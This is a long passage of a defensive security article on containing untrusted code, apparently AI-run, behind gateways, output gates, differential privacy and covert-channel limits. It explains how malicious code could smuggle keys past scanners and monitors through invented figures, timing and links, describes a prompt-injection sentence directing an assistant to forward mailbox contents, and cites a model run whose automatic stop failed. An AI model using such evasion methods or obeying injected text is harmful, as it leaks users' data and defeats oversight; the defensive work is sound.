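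Each job needs its own credentials, which should expire when the job ends. Otherwise, an attacker who compromises one job can act as all the others. GitLab warns of a related danger in its agent platform, where a job runs with the credentials of the user who starts it. Anyone who can edit the project's shared configuration file can influence what runs under the credentials of everyone who later starts a job.

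The gateway should refuse a request whenever it can't determine whether to allow it, including when the site is unlisted, the text is ambiguous, the rules file is unreadable, or a checking component has crashed. An attacker may be able to cause some of these faults, and would have a reason to if the gateway allowed requests during a fault. The attacker can also use refusals to halt legitimate jobs, but the firm will notice a halted job.

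Finally, the gateway should raise an alarm when traffic is unusually heavy. OpenAI's report lists volume detection among the protections for its approved connections. If the firm's job normally sends 50 requests of 1 KB each, the gateway could set a limit of 100 KB per job. Sending the 10 GB table would then take 100,000 jobs. The limit would not stop code from sending the key, which fits into one request.

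An alarm also has to trigger a stop that works. In the September incident, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began a review three minutes later, but the automatic stop failed and the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Exame. At 10 megabits a second, that is enough time to send 11 GB, more than the firm's whole customer table. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has since built a control that halts a model's further output within 35 seconds of a stop command. At the same speed, about 44 MB could still get out in that time. The firm could have its gateway close the job's connections when the job reaches the limit, and let a person decide whether to reopen them.

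### Do two layers multiply safety?

The figure of one in 10,000 for two layers that each fail one time in 100 assumes independent failures. If the layers share only some causes of failure, the true figure lies between that and one in 100. Let *p* be the chance that a layer fails, and *c* the share of those failures that have a common cause and disable every layer at once. The chance that both layers fail is then approximately

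*cp* + ((1 − *c*)*p*)²

The left-hand term is the common cause, and the right-hand term is two separate failures that happen to coincide. With *p* = 0.01, the results are:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two layers fail together | Three layers fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 930 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
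| 100% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

Even a 1% share doubles the risk for two layers. At 10%, the second layer is still well worth having, but a third adds almost no protection. The firm would gain far more by making its two layers less alike. Reducing the share from 10% to 1% makes a joint failure about five times rarer.

Shared software is one common cause, and it can be hard to spot from product names. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression library, that affects the proxy Envoy as well as Node.js and Bun, which run JavaScript programs. If the firm's sandbox used a relay written for Node.js and its gateway used Envoy, the same flaw could endanger both, even though the programs come from different makers. To find such overlaps, the firm has to compare the libraries inside the products it uses.

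Shared configuration, such as one settings file for both layers, is probably more common because it saves work. Separate files help less if the same script writes them or the same administrator repeats a mistake in both. OpenAI warns in its report that gaps also arise from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. A cautious firm would have different people maintain the two layers and never update both on the same day.

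Untrusted code can wait for a moment when every layer is open. Two layers that are each open 1% of the time would both be open for about 53 minutes a year if they fail independently, or about 3.7 days a year if they always fail together. Code that runs continuously and keeps trying will find either gap. Running each short job in a fresh environment gives the code less opportunity to do so.

Layers also provide no protection against a connection that they all allow. If the sandbox and the cloud network both allow connections to the package server, and the server has a flaw, code can get out even when both layers work perfectly. The chance of escape is at least the chance that the server has a usable flaw, however many layers allow access to it. A barrier beyond the server helps, such as the firewall that limits its outgoing connections. AT&T's second gateway machine served a similar purpose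 in 1990.

An ordinary probe from the inner zone can't show whether both layers work, because one working layer is enough to block it. If one layer fails unnoticed, the risk rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100 and stays there. The firm therefore has to test each layer alone, by switching off the other in a copy of the environment that contains no customer data or real keys.

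## How results are checked and released

However well the layers around the inner zone work, the firm has to open one exit on purpose to get its chart and summary. This output is the widest exit. The untrusted code writes it, and its contents should depend on the secret data. Customer data in a name lookup looks wrong to anyone who reads it, but figures from the customer table are expected in a summary.

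The *output gate* is the part of the gateway that inspects, limits or approves results before release. How strict it needs to be depends on who will read them. If the summary goes only to finance staff who are allowed to see the whole table, customer data in it does no harm until somebody passes it on, whereas publishing the summary exposes that data to outsiders at once. Documents tend to reach more people than planned, so the firm should assume that an outsider will eventually read the summary.

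### Size limits

The simplest gate blocks any output over a size limit. With a limit of 1 KB, getting the 10 GB table out would take ten million releases, or 19 years even at one release per minute. But a single release can hold 8,000 bits, more than enough for the 256-bit key.

A size limit therefore protects bulk data but not small secrets. It doesn't fully protect the table either, because a thief can choose the most valuable parts. A 16-digit card number takes about 53 bits, so one summary has room for about 150 of them. To stop the key from getting out, the limit could be at most 31 bytes, or about five words, so the firm has to keep such secrets out of the inner zone, for example by leaving the key on the gateway.

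Limits in real use are much looser than 1 KB. OpenSAFELY, a British platform for research on patients' health records, accepts files of up to 16 MB and tables of up to 5,000 rows, according to its *Requesting release of research outputs*. The firm's table would fit into 625 files of that size, so the limit is mainly useful for alerting reviewers to an odd request. Redivis, a platform for sharing research data, lets the organisation that owns a dataset limit exports by rows or gigabytes or, more strictly, require an administrator to approve every export, according to its *Usage rules*.

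The limit has to cover all of a job's releases together, or the code can send more files. It should also set an exact size rather than a maximum. If the summary can have any length from 0 to 1,000 bytes, the code can convey about 10 bits through its choice of length, even to someone who sees only an encrypted file in transit.

### Fixed formats

A gate that accepts only certain kinds of answer lets the code send out much less information than one that accepts free text. A choice from a list of eight can carry 3 bits, and a whole number from 0 to 999,999 can carry just under 20.

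Suppose the firm's chart shows revenue for each of 12 months. The gate could accept only a table of exactly 12 whole numbers in that range. The table can then carry up to 239 bits, slightly fewer than the key contains. If the gate also rounds each number to the nearest thousand, the table can carry only about 120 bits.

The gate has to supply the month names and their order itself. If the untrusted code chose the row order, it could send out another 29 bits, and if it wrote its own labels, the table would contain free text again.

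A trusted program outside the inner zone can then draw the chart from the 12 numbers. OpenSAFELY recommends much the same to its researchers, because they can correct a label without asking for a new review and because reviewers find a table easier to check than a picture. A finished picture is also far harder to control. A 200 KB image file could hold the key 6,250 times, and much of that space is in colour differences that no viewer would notice.

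Even 120 bits can hold two card numbers if the code falsifies the revenue figures. The firm might notice figures that make no sense. It can also check that they add up to a total it already knows, but this reduces the capacity by only about a tenth.

### Rebuilding the file

Sometimes the firm needs a written document rather than a dozen numbers. Document files can hold data in many places that readers normally don't see, such as comments, earlier versions and details about the author. The gate can copy only the parts the firm wants into a new file. For a report, it might keep the headings and paragraphs as plain text. It can decode a picture into pixels and save them as a new picture.

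Rebuilding the file removes scripts, links and attachments, because the new file has no place for them. Data hidden in the visible parts remains, such as a secret encoded in the choice of words. A secret encoded in the colours of the pixels may also survive, although reducing the picture's size or number of colours destroys much of it. The program that reads the original file should run in a separate process, like the gateway's other risky steps.

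OpenSAFELY doesn't rebuild files automatically, but its rules have a similar aim. It normally releases only tables, plain text, JSON (a simple data format) and three image formats. OpenSAFELY's *Updated disclosure control guidance* explains that the platform became stricter about web pages and log files because both mix results with a lot of other text, and web pages can contain code that is difficult to check. Researchers now have to remove scripts and styling from a web page before they request its release, and supply each result in it as a separate file. SVG, one of the permitted image formats, can also contain links and scripts, so the firm's gate should convert SVG images to pixels.

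### Automated scanning

A scanner searches a result for data that should not be released, such as keys, card numbers or names from the customer table. Like the request scanner in *Aegis OS*, it catches data included by accident but can miss data that malicious code has disguised.

Statistical results need another kind of scan, because a figure can identify somebody without naming them. If the summary reports that one customer in a small village is behind with payments and owes £4,200, the neighbours may be able to guess who it is. A common protection is to leave a figure blank when it covers fewer than a set number of people.

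OpenSAFELY blanks out counts of 7 or fewer and rounds the others, for instance to the nearest 5. It used to blank out only counts of 5 or fewer, but found that this revealed too much when combined with rounding, because a published 5 could only mean 6 or 7. Under the present rule, the smallest published number is 10, which could mean any count from 8 to 12, and every larger number also has five possible counts.

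Rounding also helps against *differencing*, which means learning something from two releases that neither reveals alone. Suppose the firm reports 112 late payers in May and 113 in June. Someone who knows that only one customer joined in between can work out that this customer pays late. After rounding, the figures are 110 and 115, and the true increase could be anything from 1 to 9.

Software can easily apply a minimum count to one table, but it is much harder to account for all the tables already released. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) notes that earlier automatic tools, which relied on fixed rules, could not deal with differencing, where comparing tables reveals information that no single table does. It presents SACRO, a toolkit that checks tables, plots and statistical models automatically but leaves the researcher to choose how to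 fix any problem and a human checker to approve the result.

In *Exploring automated output checking with OpenSAFELY* (2021), the Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford asked how a tool could account for risks that build up over time and between studies, and whether it should alter figures itself or only flag them. OpenSAFELY now recommends rounding all counts, because no reviewer can consider everything that is already public or anticipate every later release.

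These scans are designed to catch accidental disclosure, and malicious code can pass all of them by encoding data in invented figures. A count that is a multiple of 5 between 1,000 and 9,995 has 1,800 possible values, so it can carry 10.8 bits. A table of 24 such counts can hold the whole key, and no count in it is small enough to look suspicious.

### The airlocks of health research

Human approval is the slowest method. It is routine in *trusted research environments* (TREs), secure systems where researchers analyse confidential records and may take out only approved results. HIC, which looks after health data from the Tayside region of Scotland, describes its exit as an "airlock" in *Requesting work (outputs) out of the TRE*.

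Many of these environments follow a framework called the Five Safes. OpenSAFELY's *Releasing research outputs from the Level 4 server* lists them as safe projects, safe people, safe data, safe settings and safe outputs. The output check is one of these five protections, which also include vetting the researchers and their projects.

At OpenSAFELY, a release goes through these steps:

1. The researcher looks at the results inside the secure environment, applies the disclosure rules, and fills in a request. It has to explain each file and mention any other table that could reveal something in combination with it.
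2. Two checkers review the request independently. They see the same results as the researcher but have no direct access to the patients' records.
3. Each checker marks every file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected. If a file needs changes, the researcher makes them and submits it again.
4. Once both checkers approve, the files leave the secure environment. Until publication, only people with the right role on the project's website can view them.

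OpenSAFELY's checkers are data scientists who have taken a formal course and passed an exam, according to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025). They need this training because OpenSAFELY treats its rules as guidelines that depend on context. The Bennett Institute's *‘Safe Outputs’ and Statistical Disclosure Control in OpenSAFELY* (2023) compares this approach with applying fixed rules to every result. Fixed rules are clear, consistent and need no special training to apply, but they can block harmless results. Judging each case is more flexible but takes longer.

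The smallest count that can be released varies between environments. HIC releases counts from 5 and OpenSAFELY from 8, before rounding. UK LLC, which holds data from long-term British health studies, requires at least 10. According to its *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)*, it doesn't release zeros either. This is sensible because a zero can reveal something about everyone in a group. For example, a table showing that none of the 30 customers in a village has paid reveals the payment status of all 30.

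UK LLC most often refuses a release because it contains low counts or because the researcher hid them incorrectly. For instance, if a researcher hides one cell of a table but leaves the total and all the other cells visible, a reader can work out the hidden value by subtraction.

Reviewing a request usually takes minutes, but researchers often wait days for an answer. OpenSAFELY received 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022, according to the Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023). It answered 49% within two days and 91% within seven. In a sample of 75 requests, about 55% of reviews took less than ten minutes and about 95% took less than half an hour. A typical request contained five files, so checkers often spent a couple of minutes on each file. At UK LLC, the average release in 2024 took six days.

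These figures measure speed, but not how often checkers approve something they should have refused. An environment could measure this by mixing test files with known faults into the ordinary requests. Without such a test, it is hard to judge how much a second checker helps. Like two layers of network isolation, two checkers add less protection if both fail for the same reason, such as a gap in the training course they both took.

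The firm could copy this procedure, but it would protect less against malicious code than against careless researchers. OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Outputs Policy* warns that repeated bad requests can lead to suspension, which matters to researchers who want to keep their access but not to someone who writes a malicious package and has no access to lose. Checkers who don't see the underlying data also can't tell whether a number such as 4,215 is a real count or part of a stolen key.

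A human checker can still notice problems that a scanner has no rule for, such as a table unrelated to the job. OpenSAFELY requires outputs to fit the project's purpose and not be too large. But human checking is practical only when the workload is small. OpenSAFELY handled just over 40 requests a month in late 2022, and an AI assistant could easily produce that many results in an hour.

People can also remember results and share them outside. OpenSAFELY forbids researchers from describing unreleased results to others, copying them onto paper or letting anyone look over their shoulder. A gate can't enforce these rules, which is a reason to let as few people as possible log in to the inner zone.

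### A fixed-size result for the owner of the data

Some results return only to the person who supplied the data, so the gate has to keep that person's secrets only from everyone else along the way. In *Ryoan*, Hunt, Zhu and colleagues (2016) describe a sandbox for this case. A user might send her genetic data to a company for a health report, even though she trusts neither the company's software nor the computers it runs on.

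Ryoan runs the code in an *enclave*, a region of memory that the processor encrypts so that even the operating system can't read it. The code's output goes back to the user over an encrypted connection. The code could still leak information to the computer's owner through anything visible from outside, such as the amount of data it sends.

Ryoan fixes the size of the output before the code receives any data. A formula that the user can inspect gives the output size for each input size. Ryoan reads the complete input, runs the code, and then pads the result or cuts off the excess to match that size. If the formula gave 1,000 bytes, an observer would see 1,000 bytes whether the code had written three words or three pages.

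The code can also process each input only once. Ryoan then resets it, so it can't collect secrets from several requests. Hunt and colleagues also describe a fixed running time, but their prototype doesn't implement it.

In tests of the design with four applications, image recognition took 27% longer than on ordinary Linux, email filtering 48%, translation 91% and health analysis 419%. The health analysis did only about a millisecond of work on each record, so it spent most of its time on protection. These figures are partly estimates, because the available processors lacked some of the instructions the design needs and the researchers simulated the time those would take.

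Padding doesn't limit what the 1,000 bytes contain. If the firm later publishes a summary it received through Ryoan, it also publishes any key hidden in that summary.

### Adding noise to results for strangers

Results released to outsiders need a limit on what they reveal. *Airavat* (Roy, Setty and colleagues, 2010) considers an online shop that lets an outside expert run his own code on its customers' orders. Removing names would not be enough to protect the customers, because people had identified individuals in supposedly anonymous data released by AOL and Netflix. *Airavat* instead uses *differential privacy*, which guarantees that adding any one record hardly changes the probability of any result.

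More precisely, let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that are identical except that *D* has one extra record. A computation *F* that involves chance is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*F*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*F*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

A smaller ε means more privacy. If δ is zero, the extra record can make a result up to 10.5% more likely when ε is 0.1, and up to 148 times as likely when ε is 5. δ allows for rare exceptions, such as a result that is possible only if the record is present.

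Airavat adds random noise to the result. The amount depends on the computation's *sensitivity*, Δ, which is the most that one record can change the answer. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × Δ/ε. Suppose the expert wants the total number of items ordered on a certain day, each customer has one record, and no customer orders more than 25 items. With ε = 0.5, the standard deviation is about 71. That much noise hardly matters if the true total is 100,000, but it makes a total of 50 meaningless.

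The expert's code might be malicious, so Airavat can't rely on his estimate of its sensitivity. Instead, he has to declare in advance the range of values the code will return for each record, here 0 to 25. Suppose the code returns 1,000 for the record of a customer called Alice and 0 for all others, to reveal whether she is in the data. Airavat replaces the 1,000 with a value inside the range, such as 12.5, and the noise is large enough to hide the difference. Airavat also checks that the code doesn't carry information from one record to the next. Trusted code then adds up the values and applies the noise.

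Untrusted code could defeat this protection by hiding a record in a word, so Airavat releases no labels that the code has written. The expert can ask how many iPods and pens the shop sold, because he names both products beforehand, but he can't ask for a list of everything sold. Airavat returns a number for each label he asked about, even if the code produced no number for it, and puts the labels in a fixed order. These rules would allow the firm's 12 monthly totals but not its free-text summary.

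Noise protects less with each further answer, because someone who receives many noisy answers can combine them. The data owner therefore sets a *privacy budget*. Each number released normally uses ε of this budget, so the 12 totals use 12ε, or only ε altogether if each record belongs to just one month. When the budget runs out, Airavat stops releasing results automatically. Roy and colleagues stress that any meaningful definition of privacy requires such a limit, because enough answers, if sufficiently accurate, reveal the whole dataset.

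In tests on 100 rented cloud machines, Airavat slowed computations by 20% to 32%. The loss of accuracy varied by task. Sorting articles by topic reached 95% accuracy only with ε above 0.6. A film recommendation system had an average error of 0.97, close to the 0.95 of Netflix's own system, but at ε = 5, which is a weak privacy guarantee. The loss was greatest for text. When Airavat ran trusted code to release common search queries from AOL, fewer than 1% of about 109,000 different queries were frequent enough to publish.

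Differential privacy hides single records in a table, but it doesn't protect secrets stored elsewhere, such as the firm's key. If the code could read the key, it could make its answer for every record depend on the key. The key could then change the total by far more than the noise, which Airavat sizes to hide one record's effect. Airavat prevents untrusted code from reading other files, and the firm would need to do the same.

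### One-way links

A *data diode* is a connection that carries data in only one direction. In a typical design, an optical cable has a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, with no equipment for sending anything back, so even an attacker who controls the computers at both ends can't reverse the flow of data.

To keep data secret, the diode has to point into the inner zone. The firm can then send in the customer table, the invoices and the packages, and the untrusted code can't send anything back over the same link. A diode that points outwards lets a power station publish its sensor readings without letting anybody send commands to its machines. It wouldn't keep the firm's data secret, because a malicious package that already contains its instructions could send out the whole table without any commands from outside.

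Most network programs expect the other side to confirm that data has arrived. The inward diode blocks these confirmations, so the sender has to repeat the data or add extra information that lets the receiver repair errors. The code also can't request a package it turns out to need, so somebody has to choose the packages in advance.

An inward diode lets no results out, so it needs a separate exit with its own output gate. The firm can add a second diode after that gate, pointing outwards. This prevents anyone from attacking the gate through the exit, but it doesn't check the results.

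Research environments also handle imports and exports separately, although they do it with people and procedures. At UK LLC, researchers may bring in code and documents but not data, according to UK LLC's *Moving files in and out*. One team reviews these imports, and its reviews took a day on average in 2024. Two specialists from another organisation check tables and graphs before they leave. According to Genomics England's *Airlock tool*, a researcher importing data has to explain where it came from and whether she has consent to move it. To export files, she has to justify the transfer and, where relevant, list the participants whose data went into them. An approval covers only the uses she has described.

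### Leaks after release

A result can pass every check and still leak data later, because people open it on machines with internet access. The firm's summary might contain a link to a picture on an outside server. Many programs that display documents and messages fetch such pictures automatically, and the request includes the picture's full address. If the untrusted code has written the key into that address, the reader's computer sends the key to the attacker. The leak doesn't appear in the inner zone's logs, because the inner zone never made a connection.

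The size limit doesn't help here, because the key fits in an address. The gate should remove all links, or release only plain text and numbers. Even plain text can leak the key, because some programs turn anything that looks like an address into a link and fetch a preview. A gate that rejects web addresses in any form is safer, and a summary of the firm's revenue doesn't need them.

Tables have a similar weakness. Spreadsheet programs can interpret the text in a cell as a formula, and some formulas fetch data from the internet. If the gate accepts only numbers in the cells and writes the column headings itself, the code can't insert a formula.

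The danger is greater when the result is a program. Suppose the assistant returns a Python script that draws the chart, and an employee runs it on her laptop. The script can contain the key and send it out as soon as it starts. It can also read other files on the laptop, which the code in the inner zone couldn't reach. The firm should treat the script as untrusted code and run it in the inner zone too. If the firm needs the script outside, someone has to review it as a program. UK LLC puts code through a different review from tables and graphs, and doesn't let researchers take data out with it.

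An AI assistant may also follow text it reads as instructions. Suppose the employee gives the summary to an assistant that has internet access and can read her email. The summary might contain a sentence telling the assistant to search her mailbox and forward what it finds, and the assistant may do so even though the code could not. This is indirect prompt injection again, with the inner zone as its source. The fixed table can't carry such a sentence because it holds only 12 numbers.

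## Covert channels and how much they can carry

A gate that releases only 12 checked numbers controls what the firm's table contains, but not when it appears. Suppose the firm posts the table on its public website as soon as the job finishes. Malicious code could finish a little earlier or later depending on one bit of the secret key, and anyone watching the website could read that bit from the posting time, even if every number in the table is right. The posting time is a covert channel, like the varying machine load in Lampson's list.

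The gate can't detect this message, because there is nothing wrong with the table. But the firm can work out how many bits such a channel could carry and decide how much delay to accept to reduce that number.

### Storage channels and timing channels

The Orange Book, the US Department of Defense's 1985 standard for secure computers, divides covert channels into two types in its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. A storage channel lets one program write something, directly or indirectly, that another can read. In a timing channel, one program signals another by varying its own use of the system, which changes the response times the other program sees.

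Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, distinguish storage channels from timing channels by what the observer receives. In a storage channel, the observer gets different responses that all take the same time, while in a timing channel the same response arrives at different times. If the firm's website shows either "table ready" or "job failed" at nine o'clock every morning, the code can use the choice of message as a storage channel. If the website always shows "table ready" but the hour varies, the code can use the hour as a timing channel.

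Many real channels mix the two types. *The Confinement Problem* (Crowell, Ng and colleagues, 2013) reports Wray's objection that channels have aspects of both and can't be cleanly sorted. The label matters little to the firm, which mainly needs to know what the code can change and who can see the change.

Purdue University's lecture slides *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels* describe a method for finding covert channels. The analyst draws a table with a row for each resource and a column for each operation, and marks whether the operation reads or changes the resource. A storage channel exists if the side with the secret can change something about a shared resource and the other side can detect the change. A timing channel also requires a time reference that both sides share. Crowell and colleagues note that the method gives better assurance than earlier ones but can't guarantee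 that the analyst has found every channel.

For the firm, a simplified version might look like this:

| What the code can change | Type of channel | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the job succeeds | Storage | Anyone who sees the website |
| When the job finishes | Timing | Anyone who sees the website |
| When it requests each invoice | Timing | The billing company |
| How fast it accepts data from outside | Timing | The machine that sends the data |
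| How hard it works the processor | Timing | Other jobs on the same physical machine |
| How much heat or noise the computer gives off | Mixed | A person or device nearby |

A covert channel, like the contents of the summary, harms the firm only if the observer isn't entitled to the data. If the firm keeps the result internal, an outsider can't use the finishing time unless somebody tells them what it was.

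### The capacity of a timing channel

Early models of information flow could show that a channel existed, but not how fast it was. Millen (1987) connected these models with Claude Shannon's information theory, which defines a channel's *capacity* as the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably over a long time.

Take a channel without noise, in which the observer sees a series of identical events and can measure the time between them exactly. The sender can choose between intervals of *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ time units. Moskowitz and Miller (1994), in *Simple Timing Channels*, give a proof of Shannon's result that the capacity is

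*C* = log₂ *x* bits per time unit,

where *x* is the only positive solution of

*x*^(−*t*₁) + *x*^(−*t*₂) + … + *x*^(−*t*ₙ) = 1

The equation comes from counting messages. Let *N*(*T*) be the number of different series of intervals that last exactly *T* time units. Every series ends with one of the available intervals, so

*N*(*T*) = *N*(*T* − *t*₁) + *N*(*T* − *t*₂) + … + *N*(*T* − *t*ₙ)

For large *T*, this number grows roughly like *x*^*T*. Substituting *x*^*T* into the formula and dividing both sides by *x*^*T* gives the equation for *x*. A choice among *x*^*T* messages carries *T* × log₂ *x* bits, or log₂ *x* bits per unit of time.

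Suppose the intervals can last 1 or 2 time units. Then 1/*x* + 1/*x*² = 1, so *x* = (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618, and the capacity is about 0.694 bits per time unit. As a check, there are 89 ways to fill 10 time units with ones and twos, and a choice between 89 messages carries 6.48 bits, or 0.648 per unit. Longer messages come closer to 0.694. If a time unit is one second, sending the firm's 256-bit key takes just over six minutes.

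Moskowitz and Miller also prove that if the intervals are different whole numbers of time units, the capacity stays below 1 bit per time unit, no matter how many intervals the sender can use. The firm can use this to set a limit. If the gateway sends identical requests, at most one every ten seconds and only on the ten-second mark, their timing carries less than 0.1 bits per second. Noise would lower this figure, so the noiseless capacity is a safe upper limit.

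If the gateway limits the number of messages instead of their rate, the firm needs to know how much each message can carry. A reply that can arrive after any of 16 distinguishable delays carries log₂ 16, or 4 bits, so 64 replies are enough to leak the 256-bit key. An observer whose better clock can distinguish 32 delays gains little, because each reply then carries 5 bits and the key still takes 52 replies.

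In the earlier example, the gateway served each of 20 invoices only once, and the code could convey just under 63 bits through their order. If the billing company can also distinguish 16 possible delays before each request, the timing adds 80 bits. The total is about 143 bits, still too few for the key but enough for two card numbers.

### The Orange Book's thresholds

The Orange Book first appeared in August 1983, and the Department of Defense adopted it as a standard, with a few changes, in December 1985, according to NCSC's *The Rainbow Books*. Its guideline on covert channels names three rates:

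- Above 100 bits per second, a channel counts as "high". Many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and the guideline argues that a system shouldn't count as secure if it can leak data as fast as a common device normally prints it.
- Below 1 bit per second, a channel is acceptable in most environments, because removing slow channels that lie deep in a system's design could be very expensive.
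- Above 1 bit in ten seconds, the system should, wherever possible, be able to record the channel's use, so that administrators can detect a serious leak and respond.

The lowest figure is therefore a level for monitoring, not a limit on what is acceptable. The table shows how long three of the firm's secrets would take to leak at each rate.

| Rate | Card number (53 bits) | Key (256 bits) | Customer table (10 GB) |
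|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | 0.5 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 25 years |
| 1 bit per second | 53 seconds | 4.3 minutes | 2,500 years |
| 0.1 bits per second | 9 minutes | 43 minutes | 25,000 years |

Even a channel that the Orange Book calls high-bandwidth would be too slow to steal the whole table. But a channel at the rate the book considers acceptable in most environments could leak the key in a few minutes. The thresholds seem reasonable for bulk data but much too high for keys and passwords.

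Monitoring doesn't reliably prevent these leaks. *Detection of Covert Channel Encoding in Network Packet Delays* (Berk, Giani and Cybenko, 2005) studies how to detect messages hidden in the timing of network packets, which could reveal a compromised computer that other detection systems have missed. A detector has to distinguish a message from ordinary variation in network delays, which is harder when the message is short. The 64 replies that carry the key could easily pass as normal traffic, and the key will already have leaked by the time an administrator looks at the record.

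### Why capacity misleads when the secret is short

Moskowitz and Kang argue that a channel can be dangerous even if its capacity is zero. In their example, the first bit takes 1 time unit to send, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending *n* bits therefore takes 2ⁿ − 1 time units, at an average rate of *n*/(2ⁿ − 1), which falls towards zero as the message gets longer. Capacity measures only this long-run rate, so it is zero even though the first three bits take only 7 time units to send.

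Yet the channel delivers 4 bits without error in 15 time units. The firm's 256-bit key would be safe, since sending it would take about 10⁷⁷ time units, but a customer's credit rating on a scale from 1 to 16 would leak in 15. A channel that sends 100 bits without error in the first time unit and only noise afterwards also has a capacity of zero.

They therefore propose a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. It specifies how many bits may leak, within what time, and with what accuracy. The data's owners have to set these figures, because the right values depend on the secret.

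The time limit for the firm's key could be its expiry time. If the key expires after 15 minutes and the channel carries 0.1 bits per second, at most about 90 bits can get out while the key works. The attacker would have to guess the other 166 bits, which is infeasible. At 1 bit per second, the whole key gets out more than ten minutes before it expires. The firm therefore has to choose the channel's rate and the key's lifetime together.

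An inaccurate channel can still be useful to an attacker. An attacker who has all but 20 bits of the key needs to try only about a million possibilities, so receiving 92% of the key may be as good as receiving all of it. An attacker who wants an account balance might need only the leading digits.

Expiry also doesn't work for facts about customers. The firm can change a key every 15 minutes, but it can't change a customer's debts or date of birth. For these facts, the total number of bits that can ever leak matters, and the code may be able to continue the same message in next week's job.

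### What it costs to close a channel

Lampson suggested limiting covert channels because enforcing his stricter rules might take a lot of resources. In 1975, Steven Lipner published a more pessimistic comment on Lampson's note. He thought designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert channel "seems to impose a direct and unreasonable performance penalty" (quoted in Purdue University's slides). He suspected that closing it might be impossible on machines whose users share physical resources.

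Lipner considered giving each program a *virtual time* that depends only on its own activity. A calculation would then always seem to take the same amount of time, whatever other programs were doing. Crowell and colleagues explain that this is hard because programs share resources on almost every system, and because people have a sense of real time outside the computer, which no operating system can change.

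Engineers working on Multics, an early shared operating system, ran into the drawback that Lipner had described. According to a recollection on Multicians, a website about the system, one program could signal to another by varying its demand for processor time. To close this channel, the system would have had to reserve time slots for programs with access to secrets and leave the processor idle whenever they didn't use them, instead of giving the spare time to other users, which was the main purpose of a shared computer.

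Closing one channel can also open another. Lipner recommended giving any new file the same secrecy level as the most secret file its creator has read. This rule closes some storage channels, but Saltzer (1975) showed in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem* that it can introduce a new channel.

### Replies on a fixed schedule

The most direct countermeasure is to release results at times that don't depend on the code. The firm could post its table at six every evening, whether the job took two minutes or nine hours. As long as every job finishes in time, an outsider learns nothing from the release time. However, a table that is ready at nine in the morning has to wait nine hours. That delay hardly matters for a monthly report, but it would make an interactive assistant useless.

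Missing the deadline also reveals information, because the firm then posts a notice or nothing instead of a result. Malicious code can miss the deadline on purpose. With one job a day and two possible outcomes, it can send 1 bit a day, so leaking the 256-bit key takes at least 256 days. If the firm replaces the key every month, the attacker gets at most about 31 bits of any one key.

Wu and Ford (2015), in *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland*, apply a schedule to everything a virtual machine sends or receives. Their system, Deterland, collects the machine's outgoing data during a fixed interval and sends it as one bundle at the start of a later interval. An outside observer can learn from the timing only whether a bundle was ready on time, which is at most 1 bit per interval. Deterland doesn't limit what the bundle contains.

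It also gives the virtual machine something close to Lipner's virtual time. The only precise clock inside counts the instructions the machine has executed, so a program can't use it to measure how much its neighbours are slowing it down. The machine can still receive the real time in messages from outside, but these messages also arrive only at the ends of intervals.

Longer intervals lower the maximum leak rate but delay results more. With 1-millisecond intervals, the upper limit is 1,000 bits per second, ten times the Orange Book's threshold for a high rate. With 100-millisecond intervals, it is 10 bits per second, and the key could leak in 26 seconds. Lowering the limit to 0.1 bits per second would require ten-second intervals.

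Every exchange with the outside takes two to three intervals longer than usual. In Deterland, this includes disk reads, so ten-second intervals would add 20 to 30 seconds to a single read if the program has to wait for it. If the firm worries only about observers beyond the gateway, it can let the disk inside the inner zone run at full speed and apply the schedule only to data that crosses the gateway.

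Wu and Ford measured an overhead of less than 10% in some configurations, for programs that mostly calculate or can tolerate delays. Part of the overhead comes from counting instructions exactly, which ordinary processors don't support well. Counting alone added 30% with 1-millisecond intervals and 5% with 100-millisecond ones. Network connections were affected more, because the usual method for adjusting their speed depends on timing and behaved erratically. The prototype also supports only one processor per virtual machine, although a firm can split many large jobs among several machines.

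Slowing a machine down can reduce how much it leaks. If Deterland gives each interval so little work that the processor always finishes in time, no bundle is late and the timing carries no information. In exchange, the owner accepts a processor that is idle much of the time, as the Multics engineers would have.

### Added noise

The gateway could instead add a random delay to each reply, so that an observer can't tell which part of the delay the code caused. This is easy to build, but it only slows the leak. Lampson pointed out in 1973 that a suitable encoding gets information through reliably however small the program's effect on the system, as long as it isn't zero.

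Random delays added to hide a signal largely cancel out if the code sends the signal many times and the observer averages the reply times. With 100 repetitions, the noise in the average is a tenth of the noise in a single reply. Wu and Ford note that early proposals to add random noise offered no formal limit on the leakage.

Moskowitz and Kang work through an example in which noise lowers capacity and performance together. In their database, an update takes effect only if all 15 users agree. A malicious program with access to secrets can signal to a user without such access by agreeing or refusing. The system could blur this signal by making users refuse at random, but then honest updates also fail and the user has to try again. Their model gives these figures:

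| Chance that each user refuses at random | Capacity in bits per attempt | Average attempts for an honest update |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.33 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 4.9 |
| 30% | 0.005 | 211 |

At 30%, the noise makes the covert channel about 190 times slower and legitimate work 211 times slower. Because the two slow down roughly in proportion, an administrator who wanted to make the channel 1,000 times slower would have to make the database practically unusable.

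### The NRL Pump

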